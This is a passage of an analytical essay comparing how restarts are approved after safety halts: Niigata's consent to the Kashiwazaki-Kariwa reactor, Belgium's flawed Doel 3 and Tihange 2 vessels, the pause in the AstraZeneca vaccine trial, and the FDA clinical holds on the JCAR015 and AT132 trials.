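No statute gives a prefecture a veto over a restart. National law makes the central government alone responsible for regulating nuclear safety. According to ATOMICA (2011), an online encyclopaedia of nuclear energy, local governments have no legal power to demand safety measures from a plant, although they must respond to an accident. Prefectures and municipalities instead rely on safety agreements, which are contracts with the utility. Fukushima Prefecture and TEPCO signed the first in 1969. The agreements usually let local officials monitor radiation, inspect the plant and learn quickly of any fault, and require local consent before the utility builds or alters a reactor.

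These contracts are poorly suited to restarts. A research group of Niigata municipalities noticed that the prefecture's agreement with TEPCO had no clause on restarting a reactor after a regular inspection. After checking with the national regulator, the prefecture and TEPCO, the group concluded that local approval rested on a "social judgement" and had no basis in law or in the agreement.

The governor's power therefore depends heavily on the national government, which doesn't want to restart a reactor without local support. METI calls local understanding "essential". At a meeting of ministers in August 2025, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshimasa Hayashi described it as a precondition for restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The practice of seeking local consent is older than the Fukushima accident. After an earthquake stopped the plant in 2007, about three months passed between the regulator's clearance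 of the No. 7 reactor and its first test run, mainly because the governor had not yet consented.

### A fast case and a slow one

The process usually begins when the national government asks the governor to accept its policy of restarting the reactor. The prefecture's own experts may review the plant, and officials hold briefings, hearings or surveys. The host municipality normally answers first, then the prefectural assembly and the governor.

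At Sendai, in southern Japan, the consent process took less than two months. The industry minister wrote to the governor of Kagoshima two days after the NRA gave its permission. The host city's assembly and mayor agreed on 28 October 2014, and the prefectural assembly and governor followed on 7 November, according to an NRA table of consent dates.

| Step | Sendai 1 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
|---|---|---|
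| NRA permission | 10 September 2014 | 27 December 2017 |
| National government's request | 12 September 2014 | 21 March 2024 |
| Governor's formal consent | 7 November 2014 | 23 December 2025 |
| First start | 11 August 2015 | 21 January 2026 |
| Permission to consent | 58 days | 2,918 days |
| Consent to first start | 277 days | 29 days |

Consent probably didn't delay Sendai 1 at all, because the NRA was still reviewing the construction plan and safety programme when the governor agreed.

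The prefecture was responsible for less of the delay at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa than the figure of 2,918 days suggests. More than six years passed before the national government asked for consent, and for 32 months of that time the NRA barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant. TEPCO finished loading No. 6 in June 2025, so the wait for consent directly explains at most the last six months. But the government may have delayed its request because it expected a refusal, in which case the prefecture would share responsibility for some of the earlier years.

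No. 7 lost more time. TEPCO had completed its main equipment checks in June 2024, but the reactor was still waiting for consent in October 2025, when the deadline for its anti-terrorism facility passed. It is now likely to restart around 2030, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster*. Even with prompt consent, it would have had to stop at the October deadline, so at most 16 months of operation were lost to the wait. World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* reports an estimate that the two reactors together would raise TEPCO's earnings by 100 billion yen a year. If No. 7 accounts for half of that, TEPCO lost up to about 67 billion yen.

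### How Niigata decided

Niigata had a particular reason to be wary, since TEPCO had also run the Fukushima plant. Two earlier governors, Hirohiko Izumida and Ryuichi Yoneyama, would not discuss a restart until someone had properly examined the Fukushima accident. Yoneyama set up three prefectural inquiries, into the causes of the accident, its effects on people's health and lives, and safe evacuation. Hideyo Hanazumi succeeded him in 2018 and gave no answer on the restart while the inquiries continued.

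After the government's request in March 2024, the prefecture held public hearings and consulted mayors, and its technical committee submitted a final report on the plant. The national government bought newspaper and television advertising and held briefings in 28 municipalities. According to METI's review of the campaign, only 562 people attended the briefings, or about 20 per municipality. JAIF reported that Hanazumi considered the briefings insufficient because they were so limited in time and place.

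Residents collected 143,196 valid signatures for a referendum on the restart, almost four times the number the law requires, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal on 18 April 2025, according to the internal affairs ministry's record of petitions.

Hanazumi used an opinion survey instead. In September 2025 the prefecture posted questionnaires to 12,000 adults, with extra samples in the nine municipalities within 30 kilometres of the plant. Briefing papers from the city of Nagaoka, which is outside the host area, give these results for the whole prefecture:

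| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO running the plant worries me | 69% | 30% |
| The conditions for a restart are in place | 37% | 60% |
| The plant should not restart, whatever measures are taken | 48% | 50% |

Since 60% thought the conditions weren't in place but only 48% ruled out a restart, at least 12% seem to have thought the plant wasn't ready yet but could be one day. JAIF noted that residents who understood the safety and emergency measures better were more likely to support the restart. Better information may have persuaded them, but people who already trust a plant may also be more likely to read about it.

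On 21 November 2025 Hanazumi announced that he would consent once he had confirmed the national government's response to seven requests. He cited the NRA's approval and eastern Japan's need for electricity, and said he could not use "vague anxieties" as grounds to block a restart. He had indicated that he would resign if the assembly voted against him, and he then asked it whether he should remain governor, according to Argus' *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025).

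The assembly backed the governor on 22 December, in a resolution attached to a supplementary budget of 31 million yen. Jiji Press' *Niigata Assembly OKs Restart of TEPCO N-Power Plant* (2025) reported that the Liberal Democratic Party led both the assembly's majority and the national government. The vote put pressure on members who liked the governor but opposed the restart, because rejecting his decision could have removed him from office.

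Hanazumi sent the seven requests in writing that day. The industry minister and the head of the NRA's secretariat answered the next day, and Hanazumi gave his formal consent, according to a prefectural chronology. Nobody could have worked out new evacuation policies overnight, so the two sides had presumably settled the substance beforehand.

### What the prefecture obtained

In his letter to the industry minister, Hanazumi asked for clearer explanations to residents, prompt safety checks when new knowledge appears, and better preparation for emergencies. He also wanted the government to improve evacuation roads, snow clearance and shelters, take responsibility for problems such as spent fuel and compensation, supervise TEPCO closely, and reform the grants for areas around power plants. The government had to report its progress at least once a year.

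About 18,000 people live within roughly 5 kilometres of the plant and would evacuate before any radiation escaped. Another 398,000 live within about 30 kilometres and would first stay indoors. According to an estimate used by the NRA's secretariat, staying in an ordinary house roughly halves the dose a person would receive outside. But an earthquake that damaged the reactor could also destroy the houses, so residents would need shelters with filtered or sealed air. Heavy snow could also block the roads out.

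The government delivered its first progress report on 20 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). Of 88 places where the prefecture's evacuation roads needed work, 81 were in survey or design in September, seven were under construction and none was finished. The prefecture aims to complete 82% by March 2030. Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but the year's work on 22 of them was only design. Private companies, such as bus operators, had not started their planned talks with the emergency services and armed forces.

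No. 6 had by then been in commercial operation for seven months. Niigata's long refusal to commit probably helped it get money for these projects. But Hanazumi gave up most of his bargaining power when he consented in exchange for promises. He could have required the most important roads and shelters to be finished before the reactor started and left the rest for later, much as the NRC did with its short-term and long-term lists at Three Mile Island.

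### Paying the host communities

People in Niigata would bear much of the harm from an accident, while the plant supplies electricity to the Tokyo region. A governor who answers only to Niigata's voters has little reason to accept even a small risk for Tokyo's benefit, unless the prefecture gains something too.

In 2025 TEPCO pledged 100 billion yen to Niigata prefecture over ten years to try to win residents' support, according to Dawn's *Japan prepares to restart world’s biggest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima*. That is 10 billion yen a year, about a tenth of what the two reactors would add to the company's earnings. The national government also approved about 12 billion yen in grants to Niigata for the 2026 fiscal year, under the laws that support areas with power plants, and agreed to cover the prefecture's share of evacuation road costs.

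It seems fair to compensate people for a risk they take on others' behalf, and some of this money reduces the risk. But a large offer made while a governor is deciding can make refusal expensive, and he may accept the money without being satisfied that the plant is safe. Paying for roads and shelters is easier to defend than general economic aid, because they would help residents in an accident.

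The payments also leave out many people who share the risk. After Fukushima the government extended emergency planning to 30 kilometres, but the main grant still reaches only part of that zone. Hanazumi called this irrational, and the progress report did not resolve it. Niigata shares its tax on nuclear fuel only with the two host municipalities, Kashiwazaki and Kariwa. In Nagaoka, about three quarters of respondents wanted more tangible benefits for their area, whether or not TEPCO's management of the plant worried them.

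### Who counts as local

Municipalities within 30 kilometres of a nuclear plant must plan for evacuation, but most have no right to refuse a restart. Seven such municipalities around Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could lobby the governor and national ministers, but the decision was the governor's. In two of the seven, Nagaoka and Ojiya, 53% of respondents thought the plant should stay shut whatever safety measures TEPCO took, according to Jiji Press' *Many Locals Oppose Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Plant Restart* (2025).

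Kyoto Prefecture, which is near the reactors in neighbouring Fukui, complained in 2021 that it and its municipalities had no part in the consent process. It asked for a law to settle which local governments must agree and by what criteria. The Shimane plant's owner has safety agreements with neighbouring Tottori Prefecture and five nearby cities, but needed prior consent only from Shimane Prefecture and the host city, Matsue, according to 原子力文化 (2022). If a plant is near a national border, the excluded neighbour may be a foreign government.

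In 2018 the owner of Tokai 2, north-east of Tokyo, agreed to seek the prior understanding of Mito and four other surrounding cities as well as the host village. These cities have a good claim to be heard because they would have to receive or move large numbers of evacuees. But involving more municipalities also makes agreement harder. Suppose that each of the six municipalities and the governor could block the restart, and that each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all seven would agree is 0.9⁷, or 48%, compared with 81% if only one municipality and the governor had to agree. In practice the mayors would influence one another, and it is debatable whether the agreement lets a single city block the restart.

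Ibaraki's governor, Kazuhiko Oigawa, wants the safety checks and a workable evacuation plan for Tokai 2 before he consults the public about a restart. He told the prefectural assembly in June 2020 that he would then inform residents and ask for their views, along with those of municipalities and the assembly, according to the assembly's minutes. Two days earlier, an assembly committee had voted down a proposal for a referendum that about 87,000 people had requested. Tokai 2 has had the NRA's permission since 2018, but its owner doesn't expect to finish the safety work before 2029, so for now the plant is shut because of the unfinished work rather than the lack of consent.

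### A veto without a criterion

The strongest reason to keep host consent is that neither the NRA nor the courts reliably check evacuation plans before a restart. Consent also gives residents some influence over a danger that a ministry in Tokyo would otherwise impose on them.

Prefectural consent is, however, a poor way of making decisions. A governor may refuse for any reason and has no deadline. A utility has no ordinary way to appeal, because no law requires the consent. A sponsor facing a clinical hold at least receives a list of deficiencies and a date for the FDA's answer. TEPCO could not have known in 2017 what would satisfy Niigata, since the governor who eventually agreed had not yet taken office.

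The veto is subject to some accountability, because voters can remove a governor. Hanazumi won a third term on 31 May 2026, four months after the restart, with about two thirds of the vote on a turnout of 47%. He had campaigned on his wider record, including administrative reform and the listing of the Sado gold mines as a World Heritage site, according to Jiji Press' *Hanazumi Wins 3rd Term as Niigata Governor*, so the result is weak evidence that voters approved of the restart. TEPCO's customers in Tokyo, who bear part of the cost of delay, could not vote in the election.

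Prefectures could remove much of the uncertainty, and still keep their role in the decision, by publishing their conditions early. If Niigata had listed in 2017 the roads and shelters it needed, the government could have built many of them while TEPCO was still fixing its security and waiting for the NRA. A bill outlined by the Japan Innovation Party would remove some of the uncertainty. It would legally require the consent of governors in the emergency planning zone, and they would have to consider the likelihood of an accident, its effects on residents and the state of evacuation planning. But governors would still decide for themselves how good an evacuation plan has to be.

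## One halt, several national decisions

A Japanese governor can delay a restart because the national government wants local support first. People in a neighboring country have no such influence, even if they live closer to the reactor than many of the country's own voters. Belgium restarted two reactors with flawed pressure vessels in 2013 and again in 2015, and the second restart led to a long dispute with Germany. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020, AstraZeneca stopped giving doses worldwide after a British volunteer fell ill. Each country's regulator, by contrast with the reactor case, then decided when its own volunteers could receive doses again.

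### Thousands of flaws in two pressure vessels

In June 2012 Electrabel, which ran all seven Belgian reactors, used ultrasound to inspect the pressure vessel of Doel 3, near Antwerp. It was looking for cracks just beneath the vessel's inner lining, a problem already known at the French plant Tricastin. It found none there but detected flaws deeper in the steel. In September it found similar flaws at Tihange 2, near Liège, which has a vessel of the same design. The first count was about 8,000 at Doel 3 and 2,000 at Tihange 2, according to World Nuclear News' *Further flaws found in Belgian reactor vessels*.

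The flaws were probably hydrogen flakes. Steel releases hydrogen during casting and forging, and good forging drives most of it out. Engie Electrabel's *Hydrogen inclusions* explains that some hydrogen stayed in these two vessels and formed bubbles, which later forging flattened. The flakes lie nearly parallel to the surface of the vessel wall, which is about 20 centimetres thick.

A reactor has spare pumps but only one pressure vessel, and if the vessel broke open, the emergency systems might not be able to keep the core under water. A crack can run through brittle steel almost at once, without the steel first stretching as tough steel does. Steel turns brittle when it is cold enough, and years of neutrons from the core raise the temperature at which this happens. The danger is therefore greatest in an emergency, when cold water enters a hot vessel still under pressure.

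Engineers compare the stress intensity at the tip of a crack with the toughness of the steel. If the stress intensity exceeds the toughness, the crack starts to grow. Stress intensity is proportional to the stress and to the square root of the crack's size, so at the same stress, a crack four times as large has twice the stress intensity.

The direction of a flake matters as much as its size. Pressure pulls the wall mainly along its surface, which does little to open a flake parallel to that surface. If a flake is tilted by 16 degrees, the steepest angle Electrabel's inspection had to cover, only about 8% of that pull (sin² 16°) acts to open it, although some of the rest acts as shear. So a flake is much less dangerous than a crack of the same size running straight into the wall. But thousands of flakes close together could weaken the steel between them, and some might join up.

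### A restart with tests still to come

Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), set 16 requirements in January 2013. Electrabel had to meet 11 of them before a restart and could leave the other five until the refuelling outages of spring 2014. One of the 11 was to put each vessel under pressure and check that no crack started or grew. FANC approved the restart in May, and both reactors were running again in June.

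Two of the postponed requirements turned out to be important. Electrabel had to prove that its ultrasound measured flakes correctly and find out how steel with flakes responds to neutrons. It had no flaked samples from the reactors, so it used part of a French steam generator that the manufacturer had rejected because of flakes.

In February 2014 Electrabel cut into this French steel and found that its ultrasound method had underestimated the size of many flakes. In March it tested samples that had received more than 40 years' worth of neutrons in a research reactor, and they were far more brittle than predicted. The company shut both reactors that month, ahead of the planned outages.

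FANC had let the reactors run for nine months on the assumption that a 50°C safety margin covered the effect of the flakes, but the first direct test cast doubt on this. Since brittleness was the main danger, it seems FANC should have required the irradiation test before the first restart. That need not have caused a long delay, because each round of irradiation took about a month, plus time to test the samples. In FANC's favour, the warning came from follow-up testing it had required, and Electrabel responded quickly.

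### How FANC reached its second approval

The second halt lasted about 21 months. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels of Doel 3* (2015) describes more than 1,500 material tests, including three further rounds of irradiation. Electrabel also tested a flaked piece of German steel, left over from a reactor part rejected in 1971, and it behaved as predicted. Samples of the French steel taken between the flakes were as brittle as samples taken at the flake tips. This suggested that the flakes probably did not cause the brittleness, but nobody established the actual cause.

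Electrabel argued that the French steel was an exception. It nevertheless assumed that the Belgian vessels shared the problem when it calculated their reference temperature T, which marks roughly where the steel turns brittle as it cools:

T = T₀ + S + R + F + M

T₀ is the value for the new steel, and S adds 10°C for impurities concentrated around the flakes. R is the rise from neutron exposure, calculated with a standard French formula. F is the extra rise measured in the French steel, and M is a margin for uncertainty. At the end of the reactors' planned lives, the highest result was 115.2°C for Doel 3 and 116.3°C for Tihange 2, both below the limit of 132°C.

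A more sensitive ultrasound inspection raised the count to 13,047 flaws at Doel 3 and 3,149 at Tihange 2. Flakes typically measured 10 to 15 millimetres across, but some looked much larger because the new method recorded groups of neighbouring flakes as one. Electrabel compared the 2012 and 2014 inspections using the same settings and found no sign of growth, although FANC admitted that the reactors had run too briefly between inspections for the comparison to be conclusive.

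More than 99.75% of the flaws passed a strict screening test for fracture, and detailed calculations cleared the rest. FANC also asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to repeat the analysis with its own software. Oak Ridge put the share of harmless flaws at 99.97% and found no mistakes in Electrabel's work. This was a useful check on the calculations, but it did not cover the ultrasound inspection, so both analyses would have missed any dangerous flaw that the ultrasound missed. Oak Ridge had also already worked on the case, doing some calculations for Electrabel in 2012 and 2013.

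FANC had also appointed a board of nine experts from seven countries to examine how Electrabel estimated the toughness of the steel. In November 2014 the board thought Electrabel's work was not ready to judge. By April 2015 eight members had no major concerns, but the ninth was not convinced. According to FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015), this member thought that the steel around dense groups of flakes might have been less tough from the start. The member also worried about stresses left over from manufacture, and doubted that a visual inspection could rule out cracks in the vessel's lining.

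FANC partly agreed with the dissenter, whom the other experts had outvoted eight to one, and in May 2015 it rejected the equation in Electrabel's safety calculation. Electrabel then added the term S, and FANC accepted the new version.

Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, also had doubts. It supported the restart but wrote that the claim that the Belgian steel did not share the French steel's problem lacked "a sound and well-reasoned demonstration". The approval was defensible mainly because Electrabel had assumed the worse case and still stayed below the limit. INRAG (2018), a critical report by independent nuclear experts, points to Bel V's finding that the flaws affected the vessels' strength substantially more than they had seemed to in 2012. That finding doesn't contradict the second approval, but it suggests that FANC based the first on too favourable a view of the flaws.

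In November 2015 FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. It required another ultrasound inspection after the next operating cycle and then at least every three years. The reactors restarted in December.

### What the neighbours could demand

FANC had invited foreign regulators to its technical working groups as early as October 2012, according to Germany's environment ministry, BMUB (2016). In April 2016 the German environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, still asked Belgium to take both reactors off line until further investigations were complete. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the ministry, had said it could not confirm that they were safe, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Ageing Belgian reactors continue to cause concern*.

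The commission thought the evidence of safety was incomplete, but it had not found the reactors dangerous. FANC placed the burden of proof on the operator, Electrabel. It had told the company to show "convincingly" that the flakes did not weaken the vessels, according to NucNet's *Electrabel must prove integrity of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 RPVs* (2015). The two sides disagreed about whether Electrabel had done so.

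The two governments also had different interests. In a further halt, Belgium would have lost the output of two large reactors, while Germany would have lost little and still reduced its own risk. A German minister could therefore reasonably ask for more caution than a Belgian one, even if their experts agreed on every measurement. For the same reason, neither government was well placed to weigh the total losses from a halt against the total risk.

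Belgium kept the reactors running. A joint expert group had met in early April and drafted proposals for further tests, and in December 2016 Belgium and Germany signed a nuclear safety agreement. It provided for regular exchanges between their authorities but did not give Germany a vote on restarts.

German local government went to court instead. DW's *German city of Aachen to sue Belgian power plant* (2016) reported that the regional government of Aachen, about 71 kilometres from Tihange, had decided unanimously to sue. On 5 February 2016 the region asked Belgium's Council of State, its highest administrative court, to annul the restart approval for Tihange 2. In December it filed a second suit, in a Brussels civil court, against the Belgian state, FANC and Electrabel. The Dutch city of Maastricht, the Luxembourg town of Wiltz, and several politicians and companies joined it as plaintiffs.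 According to Heuking's *City Region Aachen and its partners file second lawsuit against Tihange* (2016), an announcement by the region's lawyers, the plaintiffs wanted the reactor shut at least until all doubts about its safety were resolved.

The ministries in Berlin and Düsseldorf had assumed that German plaintiffs would not succeed in Belgium, and in the Brussels case they were right. The court upheld FANC's decision on 3 September 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs Tihange 2 restart decision*. By then Tihange 2 had run for almost five years since the restart and had less than two and a half years left, so even a ruling for the plaintiffs would have come too late to prevent most of the risk.

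A neighbouring country could ask for information, send experts if FANC invited them, request a shutdown and sue in a Belgian court. It could not veto the restart, send its own inspectors or make Belgium accept the German commission's judgement. No Europe-wide regulator licenses reactors, so Germany could not appeal to a higher safety authority.

Neighbours have a stronger position when a country extends a reactor's life. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2020) annulled a 2015 law that let two older reactors, Doel 1 and Doel 2, run for another ten years, because parliament had passed it without an environmental assessment. Such an assessment includes consulting affected countries. But the court left the law in force for a time to protect the electricity supply, and the right to be consulted does not allow neighbours to block an extension. The restarts of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 did not extend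 their planned lives, so a similar legal challenge was much less promising for Aachen.

People across the border were in a still weaker position because they had less access to politicians. In December 2015, FANC's director-general, Jan Bens, discussed the restart before a Belgian parliamentary subcommittee (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 2015). Voters in Antwerp had members of parliament who could question him, unlike voters in Aachen and Maastricht.

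Doel 3 closed permanently in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023, as scheduled under a phase-out law Belgium passed in 2003, before anyone found the flakes. Inspections after the first operating cycle had found no new flakes and no change in the old ones, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian reactor vessels show no new inclusions*. These results support FANC's view that the flakes were not growing. They are weaker evidence that the vessels would resist brittle fracture, because ordinary operation doesn't expose a vessel to the sudden cooling that would test this.

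### Six regulators and one sick volunteer

In 2020 AstraZeneca was testing a COVID-19 vaccine designed at the University of Oxford when a volunteer in the British trial developed transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. On 6 September the company stopped giving doses in all its trials of the vaccine so that independent committees could review the safety data.

One case cannot show whether a vaccine caused an illness, because unvaccinated people develop it too. But this was the second neurological illness in the trials. BioWorld's *Carry on* reported that a July information sheet for volunteers mentioned an earlier person with symptoms of transverse myelitis. That seems to be the volunteer whom doctors later diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. BioSpace's *FDA Deepens Safety Investigation of AstraZeneca’s Investigational COVID-19 Vaccine* reported that the investigators judged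 that illness unrelated to the vaccine.

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), recommended resuming the trial after the independent review. *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine is back on track after getting the green light* (Baker, 2020) reported on 13 September that the British trial had restarted, but *AstraZeneca resumes US COVID 19 vaccine trial* (BioPharma-Reporter, 2020) gives the date as 14 September. Regulators in Brazil, South Africa and India had agreed to restarts by about the beginning of October, and Japan's had agreed by 23 October. The FDA authorised the American restart on 23 October. The pause lasted about a week in Britain and 47 days in the United States.

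### Why the FDA took longer

The FDA asked for more evidence than the other regulators are known to have requested. It wanted to know whether similar illnesses had appeared in trials of Oxford's earlier vaccines, which used the same kind of virus. The Business Standard's *FDA widens US safety inquiry into AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, added that some of the data were not in the format the FDA requires. The sources said the request did not mean the agency suspected those vaccines were unsafe.

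Looking at related vaccines might have revealed a pattern that one trial could not show, but converting files protected nobody. The extra 39 days or so therefore cannot all count as caution, and neither the FDA nor the company published how much of the delay came from each cause.

Moncef Slaoui, who led the US government's vaccine programme, said that the independent safety monitors as well as the FDA had to be satisfied before the American trial could restart, according to BloombergQuint's *AstraZeneca’s U.S. Trial Remains on Hold Pending FDA Review*. An FDA hold doesn't expire on its own, so the trial stayed stopped while the paperwork was unfinished.

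The MHRA's faster decision does not prove that it was less careful. The sick volunteer was in Britain, and so were the researchers who had designed the vaccine and run the first trials. The MHRA could probably get the medical details sooner and already knew the earlier data.

The FDA's wider search might have revealed a common harm, but it could have given only limited reassurance about a rare one. Suppose this type of vaccine causes a serious nerve illness in one person in 10,000, and 500 people had received the earlier versions. The chance of finding at least one case among them is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among 20,000 people it would be 86%. If the earlier trials were small, finding no cases would be only weak evidence that the vaccines don't cause the illness.

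By October the FDA also had information that the MHRA had lacked in September. AstraZeneca's announcement, *FDA Authorises Restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 Vaccine US Phase III Trial* (2020), said that the agency had reviewed safety data from all the trials worldwide. By then the data presumably included several weeks of new doses in countries that had already restarted. If so, volunteers elsewhere had taken a risk that helped the FDA judge whether restarting was safe for Americans. Regulators cannot all wait for such data, because some country has to restart first to produce it.

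The evidence clearly differed, but it is harder to tell whether the standard did, because all the regulators concluded that the trials were safe to resume and none is known to have published its full reasoning. But the FDA considered the older vaccines relevant enough to hold up the trial. Deciding how much evidence is enough is part of a standard, so the FDA's was probably stricter in at least that respect.

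Countries later disagreed more clearly about the same vaccine, despite having similar evidence. In March 2021, more than 20 countries suspended its use while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed 37 cases of unusual blood clots among about 17 million vaccinated people. Most resumed after the EMA concluded that the vaccine was safe, but Norway extended its suspension to wait for more data, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Revised AstraZeneca data show its Covid-19 vaccine 76 percent effective*. Norway also had the EMA's conclusion, so it was apparently less willing to resume vaccination while the cause of the clots remained uncertain.

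### A second opinion or the easiest regulator

Belgium made one decision about a risk it shared with its neighbours, while each regulator in the vaccine trials decided about the risk to volunteers in its own country. To see the effect of these arrangements, suppose three countries have a stake in a restart, and each regulator independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous restart and a 10% chance of refusing a safe one.

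| Arrangement | Dangerous restart goes ahead in at least one country | Dangerous restart goes ahead in all three | Safe restart is blocked in at least one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides for all three | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each decides for its own country | 27% | 0.1% | 27% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any one approval is enough for all three | 27% | 27% | 0.1% |

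When each country decides for itself, at least one is more likely to restart by mistake, but it is very unlikely that they all will. If volunteers in a clinical trial fall ill in the first country to restart, the other countries can still stop. Belgium's restart of the Tihange 2 reactor, by contrast, exposed both Liège and the German city of Aachen to the risk of an accident. Germany could have been sure of stopping the restart only if it had a veto, but a veto would also have made a safe reactor more likely to stay shut.

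The numbers overstate the value of several opinions because real regulators do not judge independently. They often see the same company's data and may consult the same specialists. If the data are wrong, the regulators could all make the same mistake.

The worst arrangement for safety is one in which any single regulator's approval allows a restart everywhere, because a company could apply to several and restart as soon as the most lenient one agreed. British approval, however, let AstraZeneca give doses in Britain, but the company still needed the FDA's permission for its American trial. There is no evidence that it moved volunteers or research to avoid the FDA. The American market gave it a strong reason to satisfy the agency.

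That protection is weaker when a company can move the activity abroad and needs nothing else from the strict regulator. A company cannot move a reactor, and it cannot easily take the patients in a half-finished drug trial abroad. A developer with data centres in several countries could probably move an AI training run more easily.

Early approvals can also put pressure on regulators that are still deciding. When the FDA agreed to the restart, the trial's chief investigator said he was pleased that it had "reached the same conclusion" as the others, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020). The last regulator to decide has to justify its timing, which the first is seldom asked to do. Some pressure is healthy if the delay is about file formats, but it could also discourage a regulator from pursuing a real doubt.

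Divergence is most useful when regulators publish their reasons. Belgium did this better than the vaccine regulators, even though it alone made the decision. FANC published the ninth expert's objections, so German specialists could examine them and see how Electrabel had responded. The public knew that the MHRA and the FDA had taken different amounts of time, but could not compare their reasoning.

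The timing of an objection also affects how easily a regulator can act on it. The ninth expert's objection reached FANC while the reactors were shut, and FANC could respond by asking for a better calculation. Germany's request came four months after the restart, when acting on it would have meant stopping two running reactors. A neighbour that shares the risk should have its experts' objections answered in writing before the restart. It would have no veto, but its experts could influence the decision while further tests would not require another shutdown.

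## Deaths after lifted clinical holds

Regulators restarted the AstraZeneca vaccine trials after one or two unexplained illnesses. In two trials of cell and gene therapies, several patients had already died, and the sponsor offered an explanation. In both therapy trials, the FDA accepted a remedy based on that explanation and lifted the hold. Three patients who received the therapies afterwards died of the same complications.

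### Brain swelling in the JCAR015 trial

JCAR015 was a treatment for adults with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia that had returned or not responded to other drugs. Doctors collected a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and Juno Therapeutics engineered them to attack cells carrying a protein found on the leukaemia. Before infusing these CAR T cells, doctors gave the patient chemotherapy to clear out existing immune cells. Juno had recently added a second drug, fludarabine, to the cyclophosphamide used for this step.

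In May 2016 a patient in the phase 2 ROCKET trial died with brain swelling. The FDA and the trial's safety board saw "confounding factors" and required no changes, according to BioCentury's *Juno's JCAR015 Phase II on clinical hold* (2016). Two more patients then died of brain swelling after receiving fludarabine, and the FDA imposed a hold on 7 July.

Juno Therapeutics blamed fludarabine and proposed to continue with cyclophosphamide alone. According to The ASCO Post's *Juno Therapeutics to Resume JCAR015 Phase II ROCKET Trial*, the FDA asked for a revised protocol, consent form and investigator brochure, and a copy of the presentation Juno had given the agency. None of these documents required a new experiment. On 12 July, five days after the hold began, Juno announced that the FDA had lifted it.

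Juno's explanation had some support. More than 20 patients had received JCAR015, about a third of them with both fludarabine and cyclophosphamide and the rest with cyclophosphamide alone, according to BioCentury's *19-28z CAR T cells* (2016). If seven of 21 patients had received fludarabine and the drug made no difference, there would be a 10% chance that the two later deaths were both among those seven. If the patient who died in May had also received it, the chance that all three deaths were in that group would be about 3%.

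That evidence is weaker than it looks because Juno chose its suspected cause after the deaths. Patients differ in many ways, including age and earlier treatment, and with so few deaths, at least one of those differences is likely to match the pattern of deaths by chance.

Clinical Trials Arena reported that 12 patients received JCAR015 without fludarabine after the restart, and that two of them died of brain swelling in November. Juno Therapeutics voluntarily stopped the trial on 23 November, when one of the two had died and doctors did not expect the other to recover. The company abandoned JCAR015 the following March.

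A year after the last deaths, Juno presented a more complicated explanation, according to Inman's *JCAR015 Experience Informs Future CAR-T Studies* (2017). The engineered cells had multiplied very quickly after infusion, and levels of interleukin-15, a protein that helps T cells grow, had risen. The danger seemed greatest for patients with several of these risk factors: being under 30, having received no more than two earlier courses of treatment, and having undergone intensive chemotherapy while waiting for their cells. Four of the five who died were under 25 (Xconomy, *Juno Dissects ROCKET Deaths, Will Aim Better CAR-T at Leukemia*, 2017). The product also varied, because Juno had not controlled the proportions of different T cells in each dose.

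Fludarabine remained on the list of risk factors. Patients who received it had about seven times the odds of brain swelling, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 54. The review *Clinical development of CAR T cells* therefore goes too far in concluding that the November deaths ruled out the preparatory chemotherapy as a cause. Those deaths showed that patients who had not received fludarabine could also die, but the drug may still have made the swelling more likely. Juno had probably removed only one of several contributing causes.

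Better evidence may have been available in July. Deaths were too rare to compare reliably, but severe side effects in the brain and nerves were common. Juno eventually reported them in more than half of the trial's patients, though a later review gives 29%. If they were already as frequent with cyclophosphamide alone, fludarabine was unlikely to be the only cause. Juno may have made this comparison for the FDA, but the agency had only a few days to examine it.

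*Latest Deaths in Juno Trial Puts Unwanted Limelight on the FDA* (Keown, 2016) reported that some observers thought the FDA shared responsibility for the later deaths. The criticism seems fair, though a five-day review isn't necessarily careless. The FDA accepted a single explanation for the earlier deaths from very few cases, and the terms Juno announced included no other precaution in case that explanation was wrong. Treating one patient at a time, and waiting for the dangerous period to pass before treating the next, would have limited the harm.

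### Liver failure in the AT132 trial

X-linked myotubular myopathy is a rare inherited disease that almost always affects boys and leaves most of them too weak to breathe without a ventilator. The gene therapy AT132 uses a modified virus to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into their muscles. Audentes Therapeutics developed it, and the Japanese drugmaker Astellas bought the company in 2020. A boy receives AT132 in a single infusion, which doctors cannot reverse.

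*Safety and efficacy of gene replacement therapy for X-linked myotubular myopathy (ASPIRO)* (Shieh, Kuntz and colleagues, 2023) is the main account of the trial. Seventeen boys received the higher of two doses, and three of them died in 2020. All three had liver failure with cholestasis, in which bile doesn't flow properly out of the liver. The FDA put the trial on hold on 7 May, after the first death.

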